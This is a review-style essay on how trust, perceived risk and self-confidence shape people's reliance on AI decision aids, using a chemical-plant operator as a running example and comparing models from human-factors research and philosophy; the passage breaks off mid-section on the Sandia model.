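# Trust, perceived risk and reliance on AI decision aids in high-stakes work

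## What trust, perceived risk and reliance mean when people use AI advice

A decision aid is a system that offers a diagnosis, forecast, warning or recommendation that a person may accept or reject. Alarm systems have served as decision aids in aviation, process industries and hospitals for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise on matters such as medical diagnosis, credit scoring and parole. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long tried to explain why people follow some of this advice and ignore the rest. Many of their explanations depend on how much a person trusts the aid and how much risk the person perceives. Trust and perceived risk each have several meanings in the literature, and some studies appear to disagree because their researchers used the terms differently.

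### An operator, an alarm and a recommendation

Suppose an operator is working the night shift in the control room of a chemical plant when an alarm shows rising pressure in a reactor. An AI aid that reads the plant's sensors diagnoses a blocked cooling line and recommends a shutdown. If the diagnosis is right and she does nothing, the reactor may rupture in about ten minutes. If it is wrong, perhaps because a pressure sensor has drifted, a shutdown will waste a day's production and she will have to explain it to her manager. She could send a technician to read the gauge on the reactor itself, which would take five minutes.

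The plant operator believes that the aid caught two blocked lines last year and once mistook a bad sensor for a real fault. From these beliefs she has formed an attitude, a more or less confident expectation that the aid will help her keep the plant safe. She may also form an intention, such as to shut down if the pressure passes a certain mark. Her behaviour is what she actually does. Lee and See (2004) took this chain of belief, attitude, intention and behaviour from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in *Trust in Automation*, a review that supplied one of the field's standard definitions of trust. In their scheme, trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour of letting the aid's output determine what one does.

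Factors other than trust also affect reliance. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on older automation and found that some people reported high trust but chose manual control, while others reported low trust but relied on a poor system anyway, especially when they had too much else to do. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study of current AI use, students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, which was easier to reach and let them ask anonymously. Those students had little to lose, so the study shows only that people can rely more on a source they trust less, not how often this happens in a control room.

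### Two definitions of trust

The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on how people trust colleagues and managers. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's "willingness" to "be vulnerable" to what another party does. The trusting party expects the other to do something important, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control what happens. Lee and See, writing about automation, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable.

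Lee and See's definition of trust differs from that of Mayer and colleagues. A reactor operator may readily say that a decision aid is likely to help her, because its record is good, but hesitate to stop the reactor on its diagnosis alone, because of the lost day and the conversation she would have with her manager. She trusts the aid by Lee and See's definition, but not, or not enough, by Mayer and colleagues'. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, give the similar example of a driver who speaks well of the car's navigation system but sticks to the usual route. They classify Lee and See's trust as an attitude and Mayer and colleagues' trust as an intention, and suggest that people weigh the attitude against perceived risk to arrive at the intention.

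That reading is helpful but slightly simplifies the original. Mayer and colleagues also call their willingness an attitude, and they point out that holding it involves no risk. They insist on the distinction between being willing to take a risk and taking one. They also limit their definition to parties whom the trusting person sees as acting with a will of their own. They argue that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it, and that the farmer's opinion of the meteorologists' accuracy affects perceived risk, not trust. A diagnostic aid resembles the meteorologists in this example, so a user's opinion of its accuracy may also affect perceived risk rather than trust. Applying the 1995 definition to AI advice assumes that people treat the aid as a party to a relationship, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

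Both definitions are still in use thirty years later. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, defines it as an attitude. In *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) attribute the split to automation research borrowing from theories of technology acceptance, in which attitudes shape intentions and intentions shape use. For decision aids, it is better to define trust as the attitude, because willingness and action can then vary separately, as they do in the operator's case.

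Perceived trustworthiness is narrower than trust. It is a person's judgement of the qualities that would justify trust, which Mayer and colleagues list as ability, benevolence (wishing the trusting person well) and integrity (keeping to principles that person accepts). Wisniewski and colleagues fold this judgement into trust as an attitude, which obscures the difference between the two. Two operators may agree about the aid's accuracy and still trust it to different degrees, because people vary in their general readiness to trust. The judgement can also be wrong. In their survey of work on explainable AI, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) stress that trustworthiness is a property of the system, and that people often trust models that lack it.

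Perceived risk is a person's judgement of how likely and how bad the possible losses are. Authors differ on which losses count, and this affects what their models predict.

### Complying, checking and going it alone

An operator complies with a decision aid when it recommends shutting down a reactor and she orders the shutdown. She relies on it when it is silent and she leaves the reactor alone without checking the gauges. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer separated these two responses and used "reliance" only for the response to silence, a narrower sense than in most AI research. The distinction matters because different errors weaken the two responses. Drnec and colleagues report that false alarms make people slower to comply, whereas missed events make them watch the system more closely while it is silent.

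She might also verify the aid's output by checking it against other information before acting. Suppose she sends the technician, the gauge confirms the pressure, and she shuts the reactor down. An observer who only counts accepted recommendations will record that she followed the aid. Mayer and colleagues would score her checking in reverse, because they treat monitoring as a sign that a person is not taking the risk. Visser and colleagues, borrowing from research on organisations, suggest treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions, so that a person can be high on both. On this view, she welcomes the aid's help and also watches for its mistakes. They acknowledge that the idea has had little empirical testing.

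The remaining option is to ignore the aid and diagnose the fault herself. Whether she does so may depend on her self-confidence, meaning her belief in her ability to do the task without the aid. According to a long-standing hypothesis, people compare the two, using the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence and working by hand when it does not. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested this with 80 students who had to spot faulty products in a simulated inspection. Half worked with an aid whose cues were right nine times in ten, and the others with one that was right seven times in ten. The researchers set the difficulty so that an unaided person's accuracy should fall between that of the two aids. The students were about as confident in themselves as in the better aid, although it was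 more accurate than they were. They used the better aid too little and the poorer one too much. Trust was associated with reliance on the aid, but self-confidence had no effect on reliance, which doesn't fit the hypothesis well. However, these were novices using a simple alarm, and an experienced operator has much better grounds for her confidence than a student an hour into a new task.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

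The field's terms for using automation badly come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard for the effect on the people who work with the automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

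False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose one pressure reading in a thousand signals a real emergency, and an alarm catches every emergency but also goes off on one per cent of normal readings. In a thousand readings it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm is right that it is usually false, but ignoring it may still be a mistake. If a missed emergency does a hundred times as much harm as a needless shutdown, shutting down is the better choice whenever the chance of a real emergency is above roughly one per cent, and after an alarm that chance is about nine per cent.

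People often blame both failures on trust that is too high or too low. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the aid can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the aid's capability "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust". Suppose the operator expects nearly every diagnosis to be correct. At her own plant the aid is right 95 times in 100, so her high trust is well founded. She then transfers to a sister plant with older sensors, where the same software is right 55 times in 100. Her trust has not changed, but it is now much too high. It will do the most damage when the aid's diagnosis is a faulty sensor and its recommendation is to carry on.

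Lee and See describe two finer ways calibration can fail. Trust has poor resolution when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It lacks specificity when a person trusts every part of a system equally although some functions deserve more trust than others. For example, an aid might be excellent at diagnosing blocked lines but poor at diagnosing drifting sensors, and the operator would need to know which kind of diagnosis she was looking at.

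Even good calibration does not guarantee good decisions. Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis emphasise that appropriate reliance depends on the individual case, since a person has to tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. An operator who knows that her aid is right 95 times in 100, and therefore always follows it, is perfectly calibrated but over-relies five times in every hundred. If she cannot spot those five errors, always following the aid may still be her best policy. This standard is demanding, and researchers disagree about how to score it.

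Misuse does not always begin with too much trust. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists as one cause that operators did not notice they had a choice between the automated and the manual method. If an operator forgets that she can send a technician, changing how much she trusts the automation will not fix the problem.

### What makes the work high-stakes

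A decision is high-stakes here when an error can do severe or irreversible harm, there is little time, and a particular person has to answer for the result. Nobody can undo a ruptured vessel. The technician's check would take five of the ten minutes, and a second alarm elsewhere in the plant might rule it out. Drnec and colleagues observe that if the stakes are trivial, it hardly matters how much anyone trusts the machine.

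It is harder to say where accountability fits. Mayer and colleagues describe a supervisor who gives an employee an important account and risks repercussions if the employee mishandles it. For the operator, the risk of blame also depends on whether she follows the aid. If she follows it and it is wrong, she can point to the recommendation, but if she overrides it and the vessel ruptures, the log will show that she was warned. She might therefore comply with an aid she does not trust at all, much as the employees in Mayer and colleagues' account cooperate with colleagues they distrust when a powerful manager backs the arrangement.

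Little of the research on AI advice took place in high-stakes work. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, and the most common settings were education, business and leisure. Older research on automation focused more on pilots and plant operators, but the systems they used were simpler.

Much of the evidence is reported as correlations or effect sizes. A correlation coefficient, r, shows how closely two measures move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. Its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other predicts, so an r of 0.5 means 25 per cent. An effect size shows how large a difference is. The most common, Cohen's d, divides the difference between two group averages by the typical spread within the groups. *Meaningful Associations Redux* (Dick, Comer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of men's and women's heights, where a d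 of 0.86 in a small sample meant that a randomly chosen man would be taller than a randomly chosen woman about 72 per cent of the time. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but a small effect can matter a great deal when the outcome is catastrophic.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pooled 47 experiments in which researchers had succeeded in changing what people intended to do. Intentions shifted by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36. The experiments were not chosen for their relevance to automation, but if the same holds in control rooms, a study that only asks operators what they would do will overstate how much their behaviour changes.

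That leaves three empirical questions. Does trust cause reliance, or do the two merely tend to occur together? Does perceived risk change how much trust matters? And do the questionnaires and behavioural counts used to answer these questions measure trust and reliance?

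## Models that explain reliance by trust

Every major model of trust in decision aids borrows from research on trust between people. This began in the 1980s, but later writers draw most on Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model of trust between employees and managers. That model explains trust by what one person believes about another and does not cover machines.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

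In Mayer and colleagues' model, before an employee knows anything about a new manager, her trust in him depends only on her propensity to trust, a stable and general willingness to trust other people. As she learns more about him, her trust comes to depend on how she judges his ability, his benevolence towards her and his integrity.

The same person can rate well on one of these judgements and poorly on another. Mayer and colleagues imagine a mentor who knows the profession and keeps his word but has no particular attachment to his protégée. She may hold back from telling him about her mistakes, since he might use the information for the company's benefit at her expense. A kind mentor who does not understand the company could damage her career while trying to help. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to count most early on, because other people can vouch for a newcomer's integrity, whereas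 evidence of benevolence takes longer to build up.

In this model, trust leads to "risk-taking in the relationship", such as handing someone an important account, although perceived risk also affects that step. The outcome then changes trust only by changing the trusting person's beliefs about the other's ability, benevolence and integrity. Earlier writers had described outcomes as changing trust directly. The indirect effect matters because one bad outcome can support quite different conclusions about the other person.

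Suppose a shift engineer telephones an operator to say that a cooling line is blocked and recommends a shutdown. The operator shuts down the reactor, and the line turns out to be clear. She might decide that the engineer misread the data, which counts against his ability, or that he wanted to protect himself from blame even though a shutdown would hurt her production figures, which counts against his benevolence. Retraining him would help only if she doubts his ability. If the diagnosis comes from an AI aid instead, she can still judge the aid's ability, but she can only judge the benevolence of someone else, perhaps the vendor who set the alarm threshold.

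Mayer and Davis (1999) found support for the model in a real workplace. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, they followed employees' trust in their top managers for 14 months. Trust rose after the introduction of an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable, and the three judgements statistically accounted for the link between employees' views of the appraisal system and their trust. Because the study examined employees' judgements of managers, it cannot show that people judge the benevolence of an alarm system.

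### From colleagues to machines

In 1987 Muir proposed that trust in automation develops much as it does between couples. She drew on a theory of close relationships in which partners first learn to predict each other, then come to see each other as dependable, and eventually have a faith that goes beyond the evidence. When Muir and Moray later studied people running an automated process, the order was closer to the reverse, with faith important at the start. Couples begin by observing each other's behaviour, but Lee and See explain in their review that the operators had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw it do anything.

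Lee and Moray dropped the idea of fixed stages and proposed that trust in automation depends on information about the automation's performance, process and purpose. Lee and See later built this proposal into their own model. Lee and Moray also introduced the hypothesis that people weigh their trust in the automation against their self-confidence.

Some of the research on older systems that Lee and See gathered fits this comparison. Drivers lost more trust in a faulty navigation aid, and used it less, in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, people were more confident in themselves than in an automated system whose performance was based on their own behaviour and was equally good. The comparison is less informative about someone who trusts neither the aid nor herself. Drivers in that position had a higher workload when they were given unreliable hazard signs. Wiczorek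 and Meyer's students do not fit the comparison, because their self-confidence had no effect on their reliance.

The comparison between trust and self-confidence predicts that the operator who transfers to the sister plant will rely on the software more there, even though it is less accurate at that plant and right only 55 times in 100. She does not know the pipework there, so her self-confidence falls, while her trust in the familiar software stays the same.

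### Performance, process and purpose

In Lee and See's model, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. Lee and See match these to Mayer and colleagues' ability, integrity and benevolence, in that order.

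The operator knows the aid's performance from three earlier cases, two blocked lines and one bad sensor. She knows something of its process if she learned in training that it infers a blockage from pressure and temperature together. Purpose could matter most tonight, because if the vendor designed the aid for steady running and the reactor is halfway through a start-up, she can conclude little about this diagnosis from even a perfect record.

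People also infer one basis for trust from another, for instance when they conclude from an aid's good record that its algorithm is sound. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when such inferences conflict with what people observe, and to be fragile when it rests on a single basis. An operator who knows only that the aid has always been right has no other reason to trust it after its first mistake. An operator who understands how a drifting sensor can mislead the aid may keep trusting it for tasks the sensor doesn't affect. Research on older automation supports this. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand.

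Information can affect trust by analytic, analogical or affective routes. An operator takes the analytic route when she works out how often the aid has been right and what an error would cost. The analogical route relies on categories, rules and reputation, such as knowing that the aid comes from a good vendor or that the day shift recommends it. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect. The affective route works through feeling. Lee and See quote a boiler operator who used to judge the furnace by its sounds, colours and smells. After having to work through a computer instead, the operator said, "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells."

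Lee and See argue that feeling plays the largest role in trust and influences analysis more than analysis influences it. Much of their evidence comes from a gambling task. Healthy players began to sweat before making risky choices, and started avoiding them, even when they could not yet say which choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex showed no such response and chose badly. The task did not involve automation, so its relevance to decision aids is conjecture.

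### How the loop can lock in distrust

The largest addition in Lee and See's model is a feedback loop between trust and reliance. A person's trust, workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation together shape her intention to rely on it. If circumstances allow, she then relies on it and sees how well it works, which changes her trust.

Within the loop, trust takes time to adjust. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation describes how it changes over time. In its simplest form this is dT/dt = (E − T)/τ, where T is the person's trust, E is the level of trust that the evidence supports, and τ sets how slowly trust changes. If the aid suddenly gets worse, trust falls fastest at first, then more slowly as it nears the new level. The equation assumes that the person keeps getting evidence about the aid.

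An operator who stops consulting an aid may not regain trust in it after it improves, because she no longer sees its correct diagnoses. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1, and operators consult the aid only while their trust is at least 0.6. Each diagnosis whose outcome they see moves their trust a tenth of the way towards 1 if it was right, or towards 0 if it was wrong. One operator starts at 0.70 and a colleague on the other shift starts at 0.80. Both then see two wrong diagnoses in a row. Her trust drops to 0.57 and she stops opening the diagnosis screen, while his drops to 0.65 and he keeps using it. The vendor then repairs the software, and the next ten diagnoses are right. His trust rises to 0.88, but hers stays at 0.57 because she has seen none of them.

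A modest difference in starting trust has become large and lasting, although the two users had the same aid and the same bad luck. Lee and See use this mechanism to explain why people tend to end up with either fully manual or fully automatic control, and why trust often fails to recover completely after automation improves. They also cite evidence that trust holds up better when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and rises.

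Distrust is more likely to last when a person can observe a system only by relying on it. An operator who switches a pump to manual control learns nothing more about its automatic controller. With a decision aid, the recommendation may stay on the screen, and she can check it without following it by sending a technician to read the gauge. Distrust should therefore be easier to reverse for advice than for automatic control, unless she stops looking at the advice or never learns how the cases turned out. Some people also use a system they doubt to learn how it behaves, accepting worse results for a while.

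The loop can also keep trust too high. Operators check a highly trusted system less often, so they miss some of its faults, and their trust keeps growing. In a multitask flight simulation, people who took over engine monitoring by hand for ten minutes were substantially better afterwards at detecting automation failures than people who left the monitoring automated throughout.

Lee and See's standards of calibration, resolution and specificity describe how closely trust follows the aid's real capability as the loop repeats. Specificity applies to time as well as to parts of a system. If the plant's sensors foul every winter, an operator whose trust changes slowly will trust the aid too much in December and too little in April, even if her trust is about right on average.

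### Trust before, during and after experience

Lee and See brought together ideas from several disciplines, while Hoff and Bashir (2015) started from experiments. Their review covered 127 studies, from 101 papers dated January 2002 to June 2013, in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal. They sorted the influences on trust into three layers.

Dispositional trust is a person's tendency to trust automation across systems and settings. Situational trust varies with the circumstances. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience, and has an initial part, which a person brings to her first encounter with a system, and a dynamic part, which changes as she uses it. The operator's dispositional trust may be high, so that she generally gives machines the benefit of the doubt. Her situational trust in the aid may be higher at four in the morning with three alarms sounding than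 at noon. Her initial learned trust came from the training course, and her dynamic learned trust has been changing since with the two blocked lines and the bad sensor.

The layers separate three questions that earlier models combined: why two operators differ in trust on their first day, why one operator's trust varies between shifts, and why it changes over a year. They also suggest different remedies, since training can change what an operator has learned but probably not her disposition. Disposition can also have surprising effects. In an older experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53 per cent of its failures, while those who scored low detected only 19 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

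Hoff and Bashir's review is limited as a basis for explaining reliance by trust because it included studies that measured either trust or a trust-related behaviour. Some of the factors in their model may therefore affect what people do without affecting their trust. They recognise that the link between trust and reliance is stronger in some conditions than in others. The link would be weak, for example, if a plant rule obliged the operator to follow the aid. All of the studies also predate today's AI systems.

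### How people infer trustworthiness from cues

Earlier models left open how users' beliefs about a system relate to what it is really like. The Trustworthiness Assessment Model, presented in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025), aims to explain this. It draws on research into how people judge one another's personalities. People cannot directly observe that a stranger is extraverted, so they infer it from cues such as talkativeness and bright clothes. Users likewise have to infer a system's trustworthiness from cues such as its accuracy figures, explanations, past errors or the logo on the screen.

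Schlicker and colleagues define actual trustworthiness as how well a system's characteristics meet a particular person's standards, so the same system can be trustworthy for one user and not for another. A novice might rightly accept a diagnostic system that is 85 per cent accurate, while an expert who is more accurate than that without it might require 95 per cent. Trustworthiness can also differ between people with the same standards. Suppose two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both want a melanoma detector to be 90 per cent accurate. If it is 95 per cent accurate on light skin and 80 per cent on dark skin, it meets the standard only for the patient with light skin.

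The inference can go wrong in four places. A cue must be relevant, meaning that it indicates trustworthiness. A human-like voice often persuades people, but it is not a relevant cue because any system can have one. The cue must also be available, and the user must detect it and give it the right weight. For example, the operator needs to know how the aid performs when a pressure sensor drifts. If the vendor has published only an overall accuracy figure, the relevant cue is not available. If the figure for faulty sensors is three menus deep, she may never detect it. If she does, she may still give more weight to the one time she relied on the aid and it was wrong. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that lay people give more weight to a few personal experiences than to large-scale tests, and that early errors count for more than late ones.

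An operator can use every available cue correctly and still misjudge how trustworthy a system is. Schlicker and colleagues call her assessment justified if she uses the cues she has properly, and accurate if it matches the system's actual trustworthiness. If she trusts a system whose sensor has drifted, and nothing on her screen could have revealed the drift, her assessment is justified but inaccurate. Better training would not help, and blaming her for overtrust would overlook the need for a display that shows the drift.

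Many cues come from developers' documentation, certifiers' labels and managers' announcements, and each of these groups judges the system by its own standards. Suppose the plant manager tells everyone that the aid has been a great success because it seldom recommends a shutdown and he wants fewer unplanned stoppages. The operator, who cares most about preventing a rupture, may take his praise as evidence that the aid is safe.

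In recent studies of AI systems, people report using these cues. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of people who review software changes. When asked which cues they use when AI wrote the code, 57.5 per cent of respondents chose the expertise of the person who had prompted it, and 32.3 per cent chose the reputation of the AI tool. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), users of an AI tool for research on development policy said they were reassured by citations to exact pages, by the tool's refusal to answer some questions, and by its restriction to World Bank reports. These accounts show which cues people believe they use, but do not establish that the resulting judgements were accurate. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares how students and staff see a university chatbot and ChatGPT, uses the model as a framework but does not test its mechanisms experimentally.

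### The objection that a machine has no goodwill

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to treat reliance on AI as a matter of trust. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) objects to a European Commission expert group's position that people should establish a relationship of trust with AI. Affective accounts of trust require the trusted party to have emotions, and normative accounts require it to be answerable for what it does. AI systems meet neither condition. They satisfy a "rational" account, on which trust is roughly a well-founded expectation about performance, but Ryan argues that this is only a form of reliance, and that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* similarly concludes that doctors and patients can rely on clinical AI systems but cannot trust them.

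Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, survey both sides of the dispute over whether trust needs an "extra factor" beyond reliability. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, summarises their distinction by saying that a person can rely on something simply because it has behaved consistently so far, whereas trusting someone often means counting on their goodwill and on duties that each side owes the other. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) argues that the function of trust is to help people cope with being vulnerable to one another, which it can do because a trusted person may respond to the trust. A narrow AI system cannot respond in this way, so the paper concludes that people should place their trust in those who can answer for the system.

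"Reliance" has a broader meaning in this debate than in human factors. For Ryan, it includes a confident expectation as well as the act of depending on something. An operator who comfortably expects the aid to be right trusts it by Lee and See's definition but only relies on it by Ryan's. Much of the disagreement with Lee and See is therefore about a word, and their loop would work just as well if they called the attitude "confidence". The objection is stronger against models that keep benevolence as a cause of trust, because the aid does not wish the operator well or ill.

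Lee and See reply that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers, so purpose can stand in for benevolence. This is plausible, although designers may have mixed intentions. A vendor may want both to keep operators safe and to avoid lawsuits over missed emergencies, and the second aim gives it a reason to make the aid recommend too many shutdowns. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, go further and treat trustworthiness as a property of the whole network of people and technology around an AI system. The code reviewers who looked first to the human prompter seem to agree.

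Another reply is that users attribute social qualities to machines, whether or not they should. Li and colleagues review studies in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices and behaved generously towards computers in economic games. If an operator believes, even mistakenly, that the aid is looking out for her, that belief can affect what she does. A psychological model only has to assume that she holds the belief, while Ryan's argument is about whether she should, so both could be right.

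People do not treat machines just as they treat people, however. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants were more likely to delegate to the supposed human when they thought others saw them as less trustworthy, but this made no difference to whether they delegated to the machine. Concern about how one is seen seems to be specific to dealing with people, as the philosophers would expect.

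Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that if only agents can be objects of trust, it becomes harder to say that someone distrusts a machine. Yet an operator who has seen the aid fail twice and now double-checks everything it recommends seems to distrust it. The broader use of "trust", which includes machines, is more practical for explaining behaviour, provided that nobody takes it to mean that the aid can bear responsibility for a ruptured vessel.

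### Predictions that could prove false

If Mayer and colleagues' model applies to AI advice, beliefs about benevolence should affect trust even when beliefs about ability stay the same. To test this, an experimenter could give two groups of operators the same aid and the same record of its accuracy, but tell only one group that the vendor had designed it mainly to protect itself from lawsuits. If both groups expected the same accuracy and trusted the aid equally, beliefs about benevolence would not have affected trust. The model also predicts that benevolence will matter more as a relationship develops. The early faith that Muir and Moray observed is evidence against applying that prediction to machines.

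The idea that people weigh their trust in an aid against their confidence in themselves is easier to test. If practice makes operators more confident in their own diagnoses without changing their trust in the aid, they should rely on it less. If they do not, the idea is wrong, or at least people do not make that comparison in that kind of work.

Lee and See's loop predicts that distrust persists because evidence is missing. People who have stopped using an aid should therefore regain some trust when shown a record of its recent correct diagnoses. If they do not, another explanation becomes more likely, such as the tendency, also reported by Lee and See, for a system's worst behaviour to dominate people's trust in it. The wider model is harder to refute because a researcher can always attribute a mismatch between trust and reliance to workload, time pressure or the effort of engaging the system.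 Those explanations are convincing only if the researcher measured these factors at the time.

Hoff and Bashir's layers are closer to a classification than a theory, but they suggest a prediction when combined with Lee and See's view that disposition matters most while a situation is ambiguous. An operator's general attitude to automation, measured before her first shift, should predict her trust in the aid better in the first week than after six months of regular use. If it predicted her trust equally well at both times, she would be learning less from experience than the model implies.

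Under the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, people should judge a system more accurately when they get a relevant cue, notice it and weigh it properly. To test this, researchers must record each person's standards in advance. Otherwise, they can explain any apparent error by saying that the person wanted something else from the system. The model also assumes that perceived trustworthiness is distinct from trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), lay users rated both for fifteen AI predictions. The ratings correlated at 0.93, and the researchers merged them into a single measure. Lay users may not distinguish between the two, or the questions may not have brought out the difference.

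## How the models bring in perceived risk

In Lee and See's loop, perceived risk is one of several influences on the intention to rely. Other models give it a larger role but define it differently. Mayer and colleagues treat it as a threshold that trust must exceed, while a model from Sandia National Laboratories treats it as what a person expects to happen without the aid. Greater perceived risk should therefore reduce an operator's reliance on the aid in Mayer and colleagues' model, but may increase it in the Sandia model.

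### A threshold that trust has to exceed

Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust in another party with the risk they perceive in the situation. They take the risk, for instance by handing an employee an important account, only if their trust is greater. A supervisor may therefore trust an employee as much as before and still take an account back because the client has become more important.

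Mayer and colleagues define perceived risk as a person's belief about how likely gains and losses are, leaving aside anything to do with the particular party she might trust. Earlier writers on risk, such as Sitkin and Pablo, had included any uncertainty about whether a decision would turn out badly. When a supervisor is deciding whether to hand over an account to an employee, some of that uncertainty is doubt about the employee. This doubt would count twice under the broader definition, because it would both lower the supervisor's trust and raise the perceived risk. Mayer and colleagues avoid this by assigning everything about the employee to trust.

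For Mayer and colleagues, the rest of perceived risk is mostly the stakes, including possible gains as well as losses. They also accept Sitkin and Pablo's view that it depends on how familiar the problem is, what controls the organisation has, and what other people think. Suppose the plant operator's aid diagnoses a faulty sensor and recommends carrying on, but she is not quite willing to. The plant then fits a relief valve that would vent the reactor before it burst. She has learned nothing new about the aid, but she may now follow the same advice because the perceived risk that her trust must exceed is lower.

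It is less clear which risk sets the threshold. Mayer and colleagues describe the comparison in terms of the risk in the situation, but their formal proposition refers to the perceived risk of "the trusting behavior". The difference hardly matters for their supervisor, who can avoid the risk by handling the account personally, but it matters for the operator, who has no safe option. When the aid recommends a shutdown, the situation is dangerous because the vessel may rupture, but the shutdown itself risks only a day's production. If the risk in the situation set the threshold, the operator would become less willing to accept a warning of rupture as the danger of rupture grew, which can't be right.

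The model works better if the level of trust needed depends on the behaviour. It then predicts that an operator with a fixed level of trust will accept a recommendation to shut down more readily than one to carry on, because a wrong shutdown loses a day and wrongly carrying on may destroy the reactor.

Mayer and colleagues say that what trust leads to depends partly on the available alternatives, but they leave these out when they compare trust with risk. They also give no common scale for the two, so an operator's trust rating of 5 out of 7 does not necessarily exceed her risk rating of 4 out of 7. Researchers can test whether more perceived risk reduces reliance, but they cannot predict how much perceived risk would stop an operator from relying on the aid.

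### Risk from the task and risk from the aid

Stuck, Tomlinson and Walker (2022) reviewed the main theories of trust and the limited research on risk in automation, and built a model that divides risk into three elements. Situational risk is the perceived risk that comes from the task and its circumstances, whichever aid a person uses. An operator faces high situational risk if the reactor is close to its pressure limit. Relational risk is the perceived risk that comes from depending on a particular aid. The operator may perceive high relational risk if nobody has updated the aid since the plant replaced its sensors. Risk-taking propensity is a person's general tendency to take risks.

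The threshold in Mayer and colleagues' model corresponds to situational risk. The model accounts for relational risk through trust, and some evidence supports this choice. Stuck and colleagues report that perceived situational risk affects whether people behave as though they trust automation, whereas relational risk has a strong negative relationship with trust.

One would also expect a strong negative relationship if relational risk were largely the same thing as low trust. An operator who is confident that the aid will help her is unlikely to say that depending on it is dangerous. But relational risk can still change without a change in trust when the stakes change. Suppose she believes that the aid is wrong one time in twenty. An error in scheduling routine maintenance wastes an afternoon, while an error in deciding about a shutdown may destroy the reactor. Depending on the aid is much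 riskier in the second case, even though she thinks it is equally accurate in both.

*No Risk No Trust* (2019) reports two studies of automated driving that measured situational risk (the perceived danger of the driving situation) separately from relational risk (the perceived risk of depending on the automation). In one, which used nine driving scenarios, the type of traffic and abnormal vehicle behavior made people perceive risk. The other varied the danger of the driving situation and what participants heard beforehand about the automation's reliability. Participants reported the most trust and the least relational risk when they had heard that the system was highly reliable and the driving situation was low-risk. The driving situation therefore affected both relational risk and trust.

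That result fits poorly with a model in which the situation changes the threshold but not trust. Mayer and colleagues can partly explain it, since they accept that context may alter how people judge another party's ability. For example, a driver may reasonably think that the same car copes less well in heavy traffic. The study examined automated driving in a simulator, so it is only indirect evidence about professionals who receive advice.

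The predictions about risk-taking propensity are uncertain for a different reason. They depend on whether an operator considers it riskier to follow the aid or to ignore it. People who like taking risks might follow aids more readily if following seems like the gamble, but an operator who ignores a recommendation to shut down is also gambling.

### What a person expects without the aid

Wisniewski and colleagues, who developed the Sandia model, quote Mayer and colleagues' definition of perceived risk, which refers to gains and losses that do not involve the trusted party. They interpret these as the gains and losses a person expects if she does not use the AI, and perceived trustworthiness as those she expects if she does. Each is a range of possible outcomes, some more likely than others. She compares the two ranges and is either willing to depend on the AI or not.

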